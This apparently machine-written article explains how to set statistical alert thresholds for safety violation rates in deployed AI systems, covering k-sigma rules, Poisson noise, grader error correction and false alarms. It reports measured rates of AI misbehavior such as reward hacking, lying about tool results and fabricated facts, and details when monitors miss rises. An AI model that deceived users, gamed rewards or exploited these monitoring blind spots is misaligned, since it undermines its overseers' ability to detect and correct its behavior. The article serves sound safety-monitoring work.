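# Statistical alert thresholds for safety violation rates in deployed AI systems

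## The rolling-baseline rule and how to judge it

Operators of deployed AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, track the violation rate. This is the share of outputs that break a stated safety rule, for example a rule against sexual content or against deceiving the user about tool use. Each day the operator samples outputs, and a grader (a classifier or a second language model) labels each one as a violation or not. The rate varies from day to day even when the system hasn't changed, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise is large enough to investigate. A common rule is to raise an alert when today's rate is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average of the last few days.

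The rule takes a few lines of code. Whether it gives useful alerts depends on how many outputs the operator grades, how many past days go into the average, and how much the violation rate normally varies.

### Why operators watch a rate

An operator may want to fix the cause of a single harmful reply the same day. But a system that gives millions of replies will probably give some bad ones every day, and reading one of them doesn't show whether there are more than last week. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this as a move from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" Model updates, new users, new retrieval sources and deliberate attacks can all change the behavior.

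Tests before release leave gaps. They mostly take place in controlled settings, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). User complaints leave gaps too. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a study of the image-sharing platform Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between the measured rate of violating content and confirmed user reports. People under-report many harms, and some don't report content that they went looking for. Pinterest was measuring users' posts, not AI outputs, but the same reasoning seems to apply to chatbots, since someone who asked for forbidden material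 and got it has little reason to complain.

For AI outputs, the best guide to the size of these rates is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic. A language model graded the last reply in each conversation, and the paper reports rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the assistant. The charted rates range from roughly 1 to 100. "Calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the training signal instead of doing the task as intended), occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4. The researchers used the same grading procedure before and after release. Any comparison over time needs this consistency, because a changed grader makes different mistakes.

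### The rule in symbols

Write x_t for the violation rate on day t, and w for the window length, the number of past days in the comparison. The rule uses two summaries of those w days. The mean, m_t, is their sum divided by w. The standard deviation, s_t, measures how far a typical day lies from the mean:

m_t = (x_{t−1} + x_{t−2} + … + x_{t−w}) / w

s_t = √[ ((x_{t−1} − m_t)² + … + (x_{t−w} − m_t)²) / (w − 1) ]

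The operator then picks a multiplier k, usually 3, and the system raises an alert when

x_t > m_t + k·s_t

This is the k-sigma rule, named after the Greek letter statisticians use for the standard deviation. Today's rate is not used to compute today's m_t and s_t. Tomorrow it enters the window and the oldest day drops out, which is why m_t and s_t are called a rolling baseline.

Suppose the last seven days had rates of 18, 23, 16, 21, 25, 14 and 23 violations per 100,000 turns. The mean is 20. The distances from the mean are −2, 3, −4, 1, 5, −6 and 3, and their squares add up to 100. Dividing by 6 gives 16.7, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 4.08. With k = 3, the threshold for today is 20 + 3 × 4.08, or 32.2.

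Another quiet week would have given a slightly different threshold. To see what the threshold would be with perfect knowledge, take a system whose operator grades 100,000 turns a day and whose true rate is 20 violations per 100,000. (This is the running example for everything that follows. With 100,000 graded turns, the day's count and the day's rate are the same number.) Each turn has a 1-in-5,000 chance of being a violation. If the turns are independent of each other, the operator should expect 20 violations a day, but chance decides the actual count. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when there are very many opportunities and each has a very small chance:

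P(count = c) = e^(−λ) λ^c / c!

Here λ is the expected count and c! means c × (c − 1) × … × 1. With λ = 20, about 9% of days have exactly 20 violations, and about 69% have between 16 and 24. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is √20, or 4.47. The three-sigma limit is therefore 20 + 3 × 4.47 = 33.4. Since counts are whole numbers, the alert triggers at 34 violations.

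One day the grader finds 23 violations, which is 3 above the mean, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the system sends no alert. On another day it finds 40, which is about four and a half standard deviations above the mean and well past the alert threshold of 33.4, so the system alerts the engineer on duty. If the true rate were still 20 a day, a count of 40 or more would occur about once in 19,000 days, or roughly once in fifty years. The engineer can be fairly sure that something has changed but can't tell what from the count alone. The cause could be a new model version, a group of users who have found a way around the safeguards, or a change in the grader.

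A system can be unsafe without triggering any alerts. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of the agency's statistics handbook, makes the same point about factory processes, which can be "in control" (varying only as they normally do) and still be unacceptable. If a safety rule forbids instructions for building weapons, even one violation may be too many, but the k-sigma rule won't trigger an alert while the count stays near its usual 20 a day. An operator who cares about the number of violations, and not only changes in it, needs a separate limit on that number.

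### False alarms and delay

The rule can go wrong in two ways. It can raise an alert when the underlying rate has not changed, which is a false alarm, or fail to raise one when the rate has gone up. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a chapter of an online book on statistical process control, compares these errors to a medical screening test flagging a healthy patient or clearing a sick one.

Statisticians usually express both errors as waiting times. The average run length, or ARL, is the mean number of periods until an alert. ARL0 is the ARL when nothing has changed, and it should be long. If a false alarm has the same probability α every day, then ARL0 = 1/α. For normally distributed data, NIST gives the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean as 0.00135, which would mean one false alarm in about 740 days. Textbooks more often quote about 370 because their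 charts also have a lower limit. Violation counts are not quite normal and a rolling baseline is only an estimate, so an operator should expect more frequent false alarms.

Detection delay is the time from a real change to the first alert in a particular case. ARL1, the average run length after a stated change, is the average of that delay over many cases, counting the first changed day as day one. A good rule has a short ARL1. If β is the chance of missing the change on any one day, ARL1 = 1/(1 − β).

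In the running example, suppose that the limit stays fixed and the true rate jumps from 20 to a new level and remains there. The Poisson distribution then gives these waits:

| New true rate per 100,000 | Daily chance of alert, k = 3 | ARL1, k = 3 | Daily chance of alert, k = 2 | ARL1, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 20 days | 24% | 4.2 days |
| 30 | 26% | 3.9 days | 60% | 1.7 days |
| 40 | 85% | 1.2 days | 97% | 1.0 days |

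The rule catches a doubling easily, but with k = 3 it takes nearly three weeks on average to catch a 25% rise. By then the system has produced about a hundred extra violations among the graded turns alone. Changes between these two sizes are realistic. For example, when GPT-5.4 replaced its predecessor, 11 of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues tracked rose or fell by a factor of 1.5 or more.

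Lowering k to 2 brings the limit down to 28.9 and cuts the time to detect the smaller rise from 20 days to about 4. But quiet days reach 29 more often than 34, so false alarms become about thirteen times as common. No choice of k avoids this trade-off, because the counts on quiet days overlap with the counts on days when the violation rate has risen. Xie describes the standard approach, which is to set the threshold so that false alarms stay at a rate the operator can tolerate, and then look for the method with the shortest delay.

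More data reduces both errors. If the operator graded 400,000 turns a day, the expected count would be 80 violations, with a standard deviation of 8.94. A 25% increase would add 20 violations, or 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 at 100,000 turns.

ARL0 and ARL1 don't give the probability that a particular alert is real, which is what the engineer on duty is likely to want to know. That probability depends on how often real changes happen. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* simulates 2,000 charts, half of them with a real shift, using a different alert rule. The rule signaled on 885 of the 1,000 charts with a shift and 73 of the 1,000 without, so about 92% of the signals were real. If only one chart in a hundred had contained a shift, about one signal in nine would have been real. An operator whose system rarely changes can therefore expect a large share of alerts to be false,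 even with a decent rule.

### Current practice

Few published standards exist for any of these settings. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers, and NIST published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. NIST AI 800-4 reports a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods. Participants asked for baselines, "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and guidance on how often to monitor and what to do about an anomaly. One participant called the measurement and recording of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored." These anonymous remarks come from the organizers' notes, so they are evidence of what practitioners worry about but can't be used to estimate how many operators lack a threshold.

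Practitioners' guides fill some of the gap. For example, *Continuous Production Eval*, a guide on a personal blog, recommends limits three standard deviations from the mean, with a seven-day rolling baseline, for measures such as a model's refusal rate. It advises running new systems for 7 to 14 days before turning the alerts on. The guide adds a different chart for slow drift, but it gives no false alarm rate or detection delay for the three-sigma, seven-day combination. Without those figures, an operator can't tell whether the settings suit a particular system.

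The "three" comes from Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, who devised the control chart in 1924. According to "Shewhart, Walter Andrew" in the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography* (2008), experience with many industrial processes convinced him that three-sigma limits roughly balanced the cost of false alarms against the cost of missing real trouble.

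The consequences of false alarms and missed problems may be quite different for an AI system. Losing an hour of an engineer's time is much less serious than letting instructions for self-harm go unnoticed for a week, which would argue for a lower k. A higher k may be sensible where the violation is a mild breach of tone. NIST's handbook calls the usual risk level of two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and leaves the choice to whoever bears the risk.

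The older literature gives less support for the seven-day window. As a rule of thumb, Shewhart wanted at least 25 samples of four measurements each before anyone concluded that a process was in control, and NIST warns that limits computed from little data may behave quite differently from what textbooks describe. The NIST handbook also advises against moving the limits without a compelling reason, because "changing the control limits frequently would negate any usefulness," whereas a rolling baseline moves them every day. *Continuous Production Eval* reasonably counts this as an advantage, because the mix of users and requests changes for harmless reasons and a limit from six months ago may no longer be useful. But the limits will also adjust to a harmful change if it lasts long enough.

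Pinterest instead based its alert threshold on how precise its measurement is. Dobi and colleagues smooth the daily rate over seven days, and the system pages the person on call when the weekly figure shifts by more than the minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest change that a test with a 5% false positive rate would detect 80% of the time. For three policy areas, with between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, it was between 5% and 6.5% of the mean. In the running example, their formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 33%, or a rise from 20 to just under 27 from one week to the next. Dobi and colleagues treat such figures as a best case and check them against past data, because the noise on one day is often related to the noise on the day before.

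## Turning conversations into a violation rate

The running example took the rate, 20 violations per 100,000 turns, as given. To measure that rate from live traffic, an operator picks a unit to count, draws a random sample of units, runs the grader on each one, and divides the number of violations by the number of units graded. Any of these steps can change the measured rate even when the AI system's behavior hasn't changed, and the k-sigma rule doesn't distinguish such changes from real ones.

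### Turns, conversations or users

A violation rate can be calculated per turn, per conversation or per user, and the choice changes the figure a great deal. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are signs of distress in users, not violations by the model, but the choice of unit affects both kinds of rate in the same way. One message is enough to count a user, while that user's ordinary messages lower the per-message rate.

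A single heavy user affects the three rates very differently. Suppose a small service handles 100,000 turns a day, in 25,000 conversations with 10,000 users, and the operator grades everything. On a normal day, 20 users commit one violation each. Then one more user finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards and commits 30 violations over three conversations.

| Unit | Normal day, per 100,000 units | Day with the heavy user | Rise |
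|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 20 | 50 | 150% |
| Conversation | 80 | 92 | 15% |
| User | 200 | 210 | 5% |

The turn rate is far above the alert limit of 33.4, and the user rate has barely changed. The better rate to watch depends on the rule. For weapons instructions, one determined user may be the case the operator most needs to catch. For emotional dependence, the number of people affected probably matters more. Turns are the easiest unit to sample and grade, and an operator who uses them can also record how many different users account for each day's violations.

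The conversation rate also rises with conversation length if a single rule-breaking reply makes the whole conversation a violation. If the average conversation grew from four turns to five, the rate would rise from 80 to about 100 even though each turn was as safe as before. Which replies the grader labels matters too. Scores based on only the final reply don't belong on the same chart as scores based on every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on a model update, describes both, the first in standard tests and the second in simulated long conversations.

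### Sampling and the denominator

Uniform sampling gives every turn the same chance of selection. Picking a conversation at random and then one turn from it gives a different violation rate, because it underweights long conversations. This matters if long conversations are riskier, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in them.

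Suppose 90% of conversations have 2 turns, with 9 violations per 100,000 turns, and the other 10% have 22 turns, with 29 violations per 100,000. The long conversations contain 55% of all turns, so a uniform sample of turns gives a rate of 20 per 100,000. Sampling one turn from each conversation gives 11. Switching from the first method to the second would cut the measured rate almost in half.

Estimating a user-level violation rate also requires a separate sample, because a randomly chosen turn is more likely to come from a heavy user. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first, then items from each user.

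Uniform samples contain few violations when violations are rare, so some operators oversample risky material. Pinterest uses risk scores from existing safety models to sample more of the posts that are likely to break its rules. This put 6 to 11 times as many violations into samples of the same size. The estimate must then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with ten times the usual chance counts as a tenth of an item. Without these weights, the estimated rate would be several times too high and could jump whenever an engineer retrained the risk model. But in a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, very heavy oversampling of risky items made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate oversampling did, because a few items with huge weights dominated each estimate.

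The denominator is the number of units that received a label. Operators should store it along with the number of violations, not just the rate. Two violations in 10,000 turns and 20 in 100,000 both give a rate of 20 per 100,000, but the noise in the first is about three times as large. Stored counts also make copying errors easier to find. Before their analysis, Williams and colleagues registered a rate of 74 per 100,000 for one kind of GPT-5.2 misbehavior, and later found that the correct figure was 267.7.

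### Rates in ChatGPT traffic

The June 2026 study by Williams and colleagues mainly aimed to predict misbehavior before a release by replaying old conversations with the new model. To check the predictions, the researchers also measured misbehavior in real traffic after release, and those measurements are useful here.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March, and about 200,000 from each earlier release. They sampled turns uniformly and used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, with a separate prompt for each of 20 categories. Eleven categories are types of disallowed content, and nine concern misalignment or awareness of being tested.

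The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 rates. The last column shows how far the daily rate would have to rise to reach a three-sigma limit, calculated for an operator who grades 100,000 turns a day and sees only Poisson noise.

| Category | What counts | Violations per 100,000 turns | Rise needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 156% |
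| Violent wrongdoing | Complying with requests about violent harm or related crimes | 15.9 | 75% |
| Hate | Abusive, demeaning or violent content about protected groups | 39.0 | 48% |
| Sexual content | Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 29% |
| Lying about tools | Misstating or inventing tool results | 206.8 | 21% |
| Fabricated facts | Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning indicates is not | 322.3 | 17% |

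So with the same k, the rule is about nine times as sensitive, in relative terms, to fabricated facts as to self-harm. The self-harm figure is also the least certain of the six, because it amounts to only about 26 cases in 700,000 conversations, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 per 100,000. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, OpenAI warns that the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

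These rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The researchers left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Temporary Chats, employees, and business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. They also excluded the coding agent Codex, outside developers' API traffic, and any conversation with a file attachment. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the rates in the missing traffic could well be higher. An operator's rates may also differ if its product reads uploaded documents or writes code.

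For the misalignment categories, the grader also read the model's private reasoning. Many operators rent a model and never see that reasoning, so their graders may measure something different for the same category. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this by using public conversations to predict ChatGPT's rates, with and without the reasoning. The average prediction was off by a factor of 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. Removing the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as certain.

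### How grader errors hide a rise

Every rate in the table is a count of what the grader flagged, and graders make mistakes. Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity, r, is the share of real violations that the grader flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true violation rate, the measured rate p is

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

A grader that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 2,000 can still produce mostly false flags when violations are rare. If 20 of every 100,000 turns are violations and the grader's sensitivity is 0.9, it flags 18 real violations and about 50 harmless replies. The measured rate is then about 68 per 100,000, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies are mistakes.

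If the true rate doubles to 40, the grader finds 36 of the violations and still adds its 50 false positives, so the measured rate is about 86. With a perfect grader, the doubling would be a rise of 4.5 standard deviations. With this grader, the measured rate rises by 18, which is about 2.2 standard deviations of 8.25 each. The three-sigma limit is now 92.7, and the chance of an alert on any one day is about 24%, compared with 85% for a perfect grader. The operator therefore waits a little over four days for an alert on average, instead of 1.2.

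When violations are rare, false positives usually distort the measured rate more than missed violations do, because harmless turns outnumber violations by thousands to one. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their grading prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports figures for a grader that read the reasoning of GPT-5's "thinking" version for signs of deception. The grader flagged about 2.1% of responses in production-like traffic. On an internal test set, its precision (the share of flagged responses that really were deceptive) was 81%, and its sensitivity was 84%. If those figures also held in traffic, about 1.7% of responses were correctly flagged and 0.4% (400 per 100,000) were false positives. The true rate would be about 2.0%, close to the flagged rate, because the false positives and missed cases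 nearly cancel. But a grader with that many false positives would be useless for a violation that occurs 20 times per 100,000 responses.

Very low sensitivity can be just as bad. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a sensitivity of about 0.2 for a language-model grader of agents that carry out transactions. In the running example, a grader with that sensitivity and no false positives would find 4 violations a day, and 8 if the true rate doubled, a rise of only two standard deviations. If such a grader finds no violations, the operator learns almost nothing about the true rate.

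### Correcting the rate

An operator who knows r and f can solve the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. A measured rate of 68 gives a corrected rate of (68 − 50) / (0.9 − 0.0005), or 20, and a measured rate of 86 gives 40.

The correction fixes the level of the measured rate but doesn't make an increase easier to detect. It subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it scales the noise and the signal by the same factor. The corrected rate has a standard deviation of 9.2, so a doubling from 20 to 40 is still a rise of 2.2 standard deviations.

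In practice r and f are estimates too, and they add uncertainty of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

Var(θ) ≈ [ Var(p) + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless turns and violations that people have checked. For rare violations, the middle term dominates. If people check 10,000 harmless turns, they should find about 5 false positives, give or take 2.2, so the estimate of f is 50 per 100,000, give or take 22. The corrected rate is 20 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 27. Checking 100,000 harmless turns would still leave a standard error of about 12.

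Estimates this imprecise can fall below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to film recommendations with only three human-labeled negative examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. Doing this is reasonable for a published estimate but risky in a daily series, because it can hide a real rise while the corrected values are still below zero.

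Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed labeling budget. With the error rates in the running example, their formula calls for labeling about 100 harmless outputs for every violation. If the aim is to estimate the level of the violation rate, however, the labels in this example would be better spent on counting violations directly, because false positives outnumber real violations. The grader is still needed for a daily figure, since nobody can read 100,000 turns a day.

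Uncertainty in f matters less for an alert than for a report on the level, provided the operator uses one estimate for the whole series. An error in that estimate shifts every day's rate by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between days. Re-estimating f each morning from a few hundred new labels would add noise to those differences. It seems best to run the alert on the uncorrected rate and apply the correction only when reporting the level. Dobi and colleagues do roughly this, turning the correction on when the estimated false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between grader and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect.

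To notice when r and f change, the operator needs an audit sample, a random part of each day's sample that people also label. Dobi and colleagues draw theirs with the same method as the main sample, because error rates from a convenient set of test cases may not apply to real traffic. Auditing flagged replies takes little work. In the running example there are 68 a day, and reviewers who read them all would confirm about 18. If the violation rate doubled, they would confirm about 36, a rise of 4.2 standard deviations, which recovers nearly all of the lost signal. Missed violations are much harder to audit because there are only two a day among almost 100,000 unflagged turns. Sensitivity therefore usually has to be estimated from a collection of known violations, which may be easier to spot than the ones the grader misses.

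Human labels aren't perfect either. In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers was more accurate than a single review.

### When the grader changes

Suppose the operator switches to a newer grader with the same sensitivity but 75 false positives per 100,000 instead of 50. The measured rate goes from 68 to 93, a rise of 25, whereas a real doubling of violations raised it by only 18. The new level is just above the alert limit of 92.7, so the rule will raise an alert on about half of days until the new values fill the baseline.

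Ordinary tests of the grader probably wouldn't have revealed the difference. On 1,000 harmless replies, the old version would average 0.5 mistakes and the new one 0.75. Larger differences between graders are common. In one policy area at Pinterest, sensitivity varied by 18 percentage points across the individual models that Dobi and colleagues tested.

The operator can correct for this by running the new grader on stored turns from at least one full baseline window before switching, then computing a new mean and standard deviation. Today's rate and its baseline then come from the same grader. The comparison between the two graders is also precise because both label the same turns. Over seven days the new grader would flag about 175 extra turns, a shift of 25 per 100,000 with a standard error of about 2.

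This works only if the operator has kept the sampled conversations and a record of the grading model, prompt and policy text behind each label. If privacy rules require deletion before then, the operator can instead run both graders on the same new traffic for one window and then switch.

OpenAI re-grades for the same reason. Williams and colleagues recomputed GPT-5's scores on a set of difficult prompts because the graders had changed since the original safety report. OpenAI now warns that scores from older reports are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies and datasets change as well.

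A company that supplies the grading model may update it without notice, so operators should pin a specific version where they can. They can also detect updates by having the grader label the same few thousand borderline replies every day and checking whether the number of flags changes.

A grader's error rates can change even if the grader stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that estimates of r and f carry over from one monitored model to another only if the grader makes the same errors on both. A new release with a different writing style may break that assumption, so it calls for a fresh audit.

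### Late labels and incomplete days

Grading takes time. At Pinterest, labels from language models arrive in under 24 hours, whereas human review took days to weeks. When an alert runs at midnight, the grader may have finished only 70,000 of the day's 100,000 sampled turns, with 14 violations among them. Dividing by the 70,000 graded turns gives a rate of 20 per 100,000 turns, while dividing by all 100,000 gives only 14, which could easily hide a real rise.

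Even the second figure is right only if the missing turns resemble the rest. They may not, because graders are more likely to time out on long conversations. In the earlier example, losing all the 22-turn conversations would cut the rate from 20 to 9.

Losing data at random still makes the day's measured rate noisier. With 50,000 graded turns and an unchanged true rate, the measured rate exceeds 33.4 per 100,000 on about 2.7% of days, compared with 0.27% for a full sample. The limit should therefore depend on the number of turns graded that day. If n is that number and m is the baseline rate as a fraction, the three-sigma limit under Poisson noise is m + 3√(m/n). For 50,000 turns, this gives 39 per 100,000.

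If a day's sample is too small, it is better not to test that day. When Williams and colleagues compared weeks, they dropped any week with less than half the median sample. A daily rule can use a similar cutoff, with a separate warning that data are missing.

A missing day should never enter the baseline as a zero. The seven-day example from the previous section had a threshold of 32.2. If an outage had caused the day with 14 violations to be recorded as zero, the mean would have fallen to 18, but the standard deviation would have more than doubled and the threshold would have risen to 43.6. Until the zero left the window, the inflated threshold would cause the rule to miss many days on which the true rate had doubled.

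Labels can also change later, as when reviewers overturn the grader's decisions. Dobi and colleagues correct the affected days if they confirm that the grader was biased. But comparing uncorrected current counts with a corrected baseline can cause false alerts. If reviewers have removed the false positives from last week's counts, the baseline is about 18 while today's unreviewed count is about 68, so the rule will raise an alert every day. The operator can avoid this by keeping the original grader labels in a separate series and using only that series for the alert.

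## How often the rule raises false alarms

The earlier figure of one false alarm in about 740 days was for a single, normally distributed rate checked once a day. But violation counts aren't quite normal, and most operators watch many rates at once, sometimes every hour. To isolate these two effects, we assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly and that days are independent. False alarms are more frequent if the operator estimates the baseline from a short window or if violations arrive in clusters.

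### From a daily chance to an average wait

If each check has probability α of giving a false alarm, the chance of getting through t checks without one is (1 − α)^t. The average wait is the chance that it lasts beyond zero checks, plus the chance that it lasts beyond one check, and so on:

ARL0 = 1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … = 1/α

The normal distribution then gives these average waits before a false alarm when the alert triggers only on increases. The last column gives the waits for a chart that also has a lower limit.

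| k | Chance per check | ARL0 in checks | Checking daily | Checking hourly | ARL0 with a lower limit too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0228 | 44 | 6 weeks | 2 days | 22 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 741 | 2 years | 31 days | 370 |
| 4 | 0.0000317 | 31,600 | 86 years | 3.6 years | 15,800 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million | 9,600 years | 400 years | 1.7 million |

ARL0 is measured in checks, so the time it represents depends on how often the operator checks. Pestana and Brilhante (2026), in *A digital pheromone-based approach for in-control/out-of-control classification*, describe a potato chip factory that takes a set of oil temperatures every two minutes. There, an ARL0 of 370 means a false alarm every 12.3 hours of production on average. The chart signaled even on a day when the factory never stopped the line, and the researchers judged that it would cause far too many stoppages.

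The wait for a false alarm also varies widely around its average. With k = 3 and daily checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4% in the first month and 39% in the first year. One early false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is wrong.

### Why counts behave differently

A Poisson distribution has a longer tail on the high side, especially when the expected count is small, so high counts are more common than under a normal distribution. In the running example, with 20 expected violations a day, the exact chance of 34 or more is 0.0027, twice what the normal distribution gives, which reduces ARL0 from 741 days to 372.

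The normal approximation's error grows with k. At k = 4, the exact false alarm probability is about 7 times the approximate one, which reduces the average time between false alarms from the 86 years in the table to 13. At k = 5, the exact probability is about 19 times the approximate one.

*Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) points out that standard charts for counts, which place limits symmetrically around the mean, don't protect equally against false alarms on both sides. With an expected count of 20, chance alone takes the count above the upper three-sigma limit about ten times as often as below the lower one.

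Counts are also whole numbers, so the false alarm rate changes in jumps. With an expected count of 0.2, an alert at one violation gives a false alarm every 5.5 checks on average, an alert at two every 57, and an alert at three every 871. Jumps occur at higher counts too. If the baseline mean rises from 19.68 to 19.70, the three-sigma limit passes 33, so the alert threshold rises from 33 violations to 34 and the average time between false alarms (ARL0) increases from about 270 days to about 470.

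The next table shows both effects. The middle columns are based on the three-sigma formula, and the last two are based on the lowest count whose exact false alarm probability is at most 0.00135.

| Expected count | Three-sigma rule alerts at | Exact chance per check | ARL0 | Exact limit alerts at | ARL0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0175 | 57 | 3 | 871 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0037 | 273 | 6 | 1,683 |
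| 5 | 12 | 0.0055 | 183 | 14 | 1,433 |
| 20 | 34 | 0.0027 | 372 | 36 | 1,244 |
| 100 | 131 | 0.0017 | 586 | 132 | 789 |

An expected count of 5 gives more false alarms than an expected count of 1 because of where the limits fall relative to whole numbers. It can also matter whether the code alerts "above" the limit or "at or above" it. For an expected count of 1, the limit is exactly 4, so alerting at 4 instead of 5 would cut ARL0 from 273 checks to 53.

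At an expected count of 20, the false alarm rate for three-sigma alerts is still double the rate given by the normal approximation. Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, cites a common guideline that the approximation is reasonable for expected counts of 10 or more. That guideline is too generous for three-sigma alerts, though it may be good enough for the middle of the distribution.

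### Exact limits and the square-root shortcut

The simplest remedy, shown in the table's last two columns, is to choose α and set the threshold at the smallest count c for which P(count ≥ c) ≤ α. Most statistics software can compute c in one line. Because only certain values of ARL0 are possible, Bourazas advises choosing the one nearest the target and reporting the value the chart achieves. The same calculation works for a day with an incomplete sample, using a smaller expected count.

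Strictly, the number of violations among n graded turns follows a binomial distribution, which has a slightly smaller variance than the Poisson. The difference is negligible for 20 violations in 100,000 turns, but it begins to matter for outcomes that occur in several percent of turns, such as refusals. An operator tracking those outcomes should use exact binomial limits instead.

A shortcut is to apply the rule to the square root of the count. Twice the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation close to 1 whatever the expected count, so the rule becomes 2√x > 2√λ + k, where x is the count and λ its expected value. Squaring both sides gives

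x > λ + k√λ + k²/4

The transformation thus adds k²/4 to the ordinary limit, or 2.25 when k = 3. The resulting alert levels match the exact ones for expected counts of 5 and 20, but the level is one violation too strict at 100. The transformation works badly for small counts. At an expected count of 1, it raises the alert level to 7 violations and ARL0 to about 12,000 checks, so the exact limit is safer.

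Raising the alert threshold from 34 violations to 36 increases the average time to detect a 25% rise in the violation rate from 20 days to 45. The average time to detect a doubling increases only from 1.2 days to 1.3. The old threshold caught small rises sooner partly because its false alarm rate was higher than the operator intended.

### Many categories, hours and regions

An operator who checks 20 categories every hour makes 480 checks a day. If each check has a 0.00135 probability of a false alarm, that gives an average of 0.65 false alarms a day. Splitting each category into ten regions raises the number of checks to 4,800 and the false alarms to 6.5 a day.

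These figures use the normal probability, and the exact figures are much higher because splitting the data also shrinks the counts. Suppose every category has the running example's 20 violations a day, spread evenly over the hours. The expected count per hour is 0.83, the three-sigma rule alerts at 4, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.0104, so the 20 categories give 5 false alarms a day. If each category is also split equally across ten regions, the expected count per hour is 0.083 and the limit is 0.95, so a single violation triggers an alert. The operator would get about 384 alerts a day from 400 violations, or almost one per violation.

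It is usually better to run the alert on the combined count and break the count down by region after the alert triggers. The exception is a problem likely to affect only one region, such as a faulty translation, because the combined count could hide it.

The standard correction for many checks is Bonferroni's, which divides the acceptable false alarm probability by the number of checks. If the acceptable chance of any false alarm among 20 daily checks is 0.00135, the chance allowed for each category is 0.0000675. For an expected count of 20, this raises the alert threshold from 36 violations to 40.

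| New true rate per 100,000 | Average wait, one category (alert at 36) | Average wait, 20 categories (alert at 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 days | 290 days |
| 30 | 6.4 days | 22 days |
| 40 | 1.3 days | 1.9 days |

The correction costs little for a doubling but makes the rule almost useless for a 25% rise. Much of that cost comes from judging each day separately. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, an overview of the field, give a lower bound on the delay of any detector, which for long run lengths is approximately

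delay ≥ ln(ARL0) / I

The quantity I is the average evidence of the change in one day's data. For Poisson counts that rise from λ₀ to λ₁, I = λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀). A rise from 20 to 25 gives 0.58, so multiplying ARL0 by 20 adds ln(20)/0.58, or about 5 days, to the bound. The same increase in ARL0 adds 245 days to the k-sigma rule's wait. The bound is only approximate at realistic run lengths, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an operator with many categories would benefit greatly from methods that accumulate evidence over several days.

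### Controlling the share of false alerts

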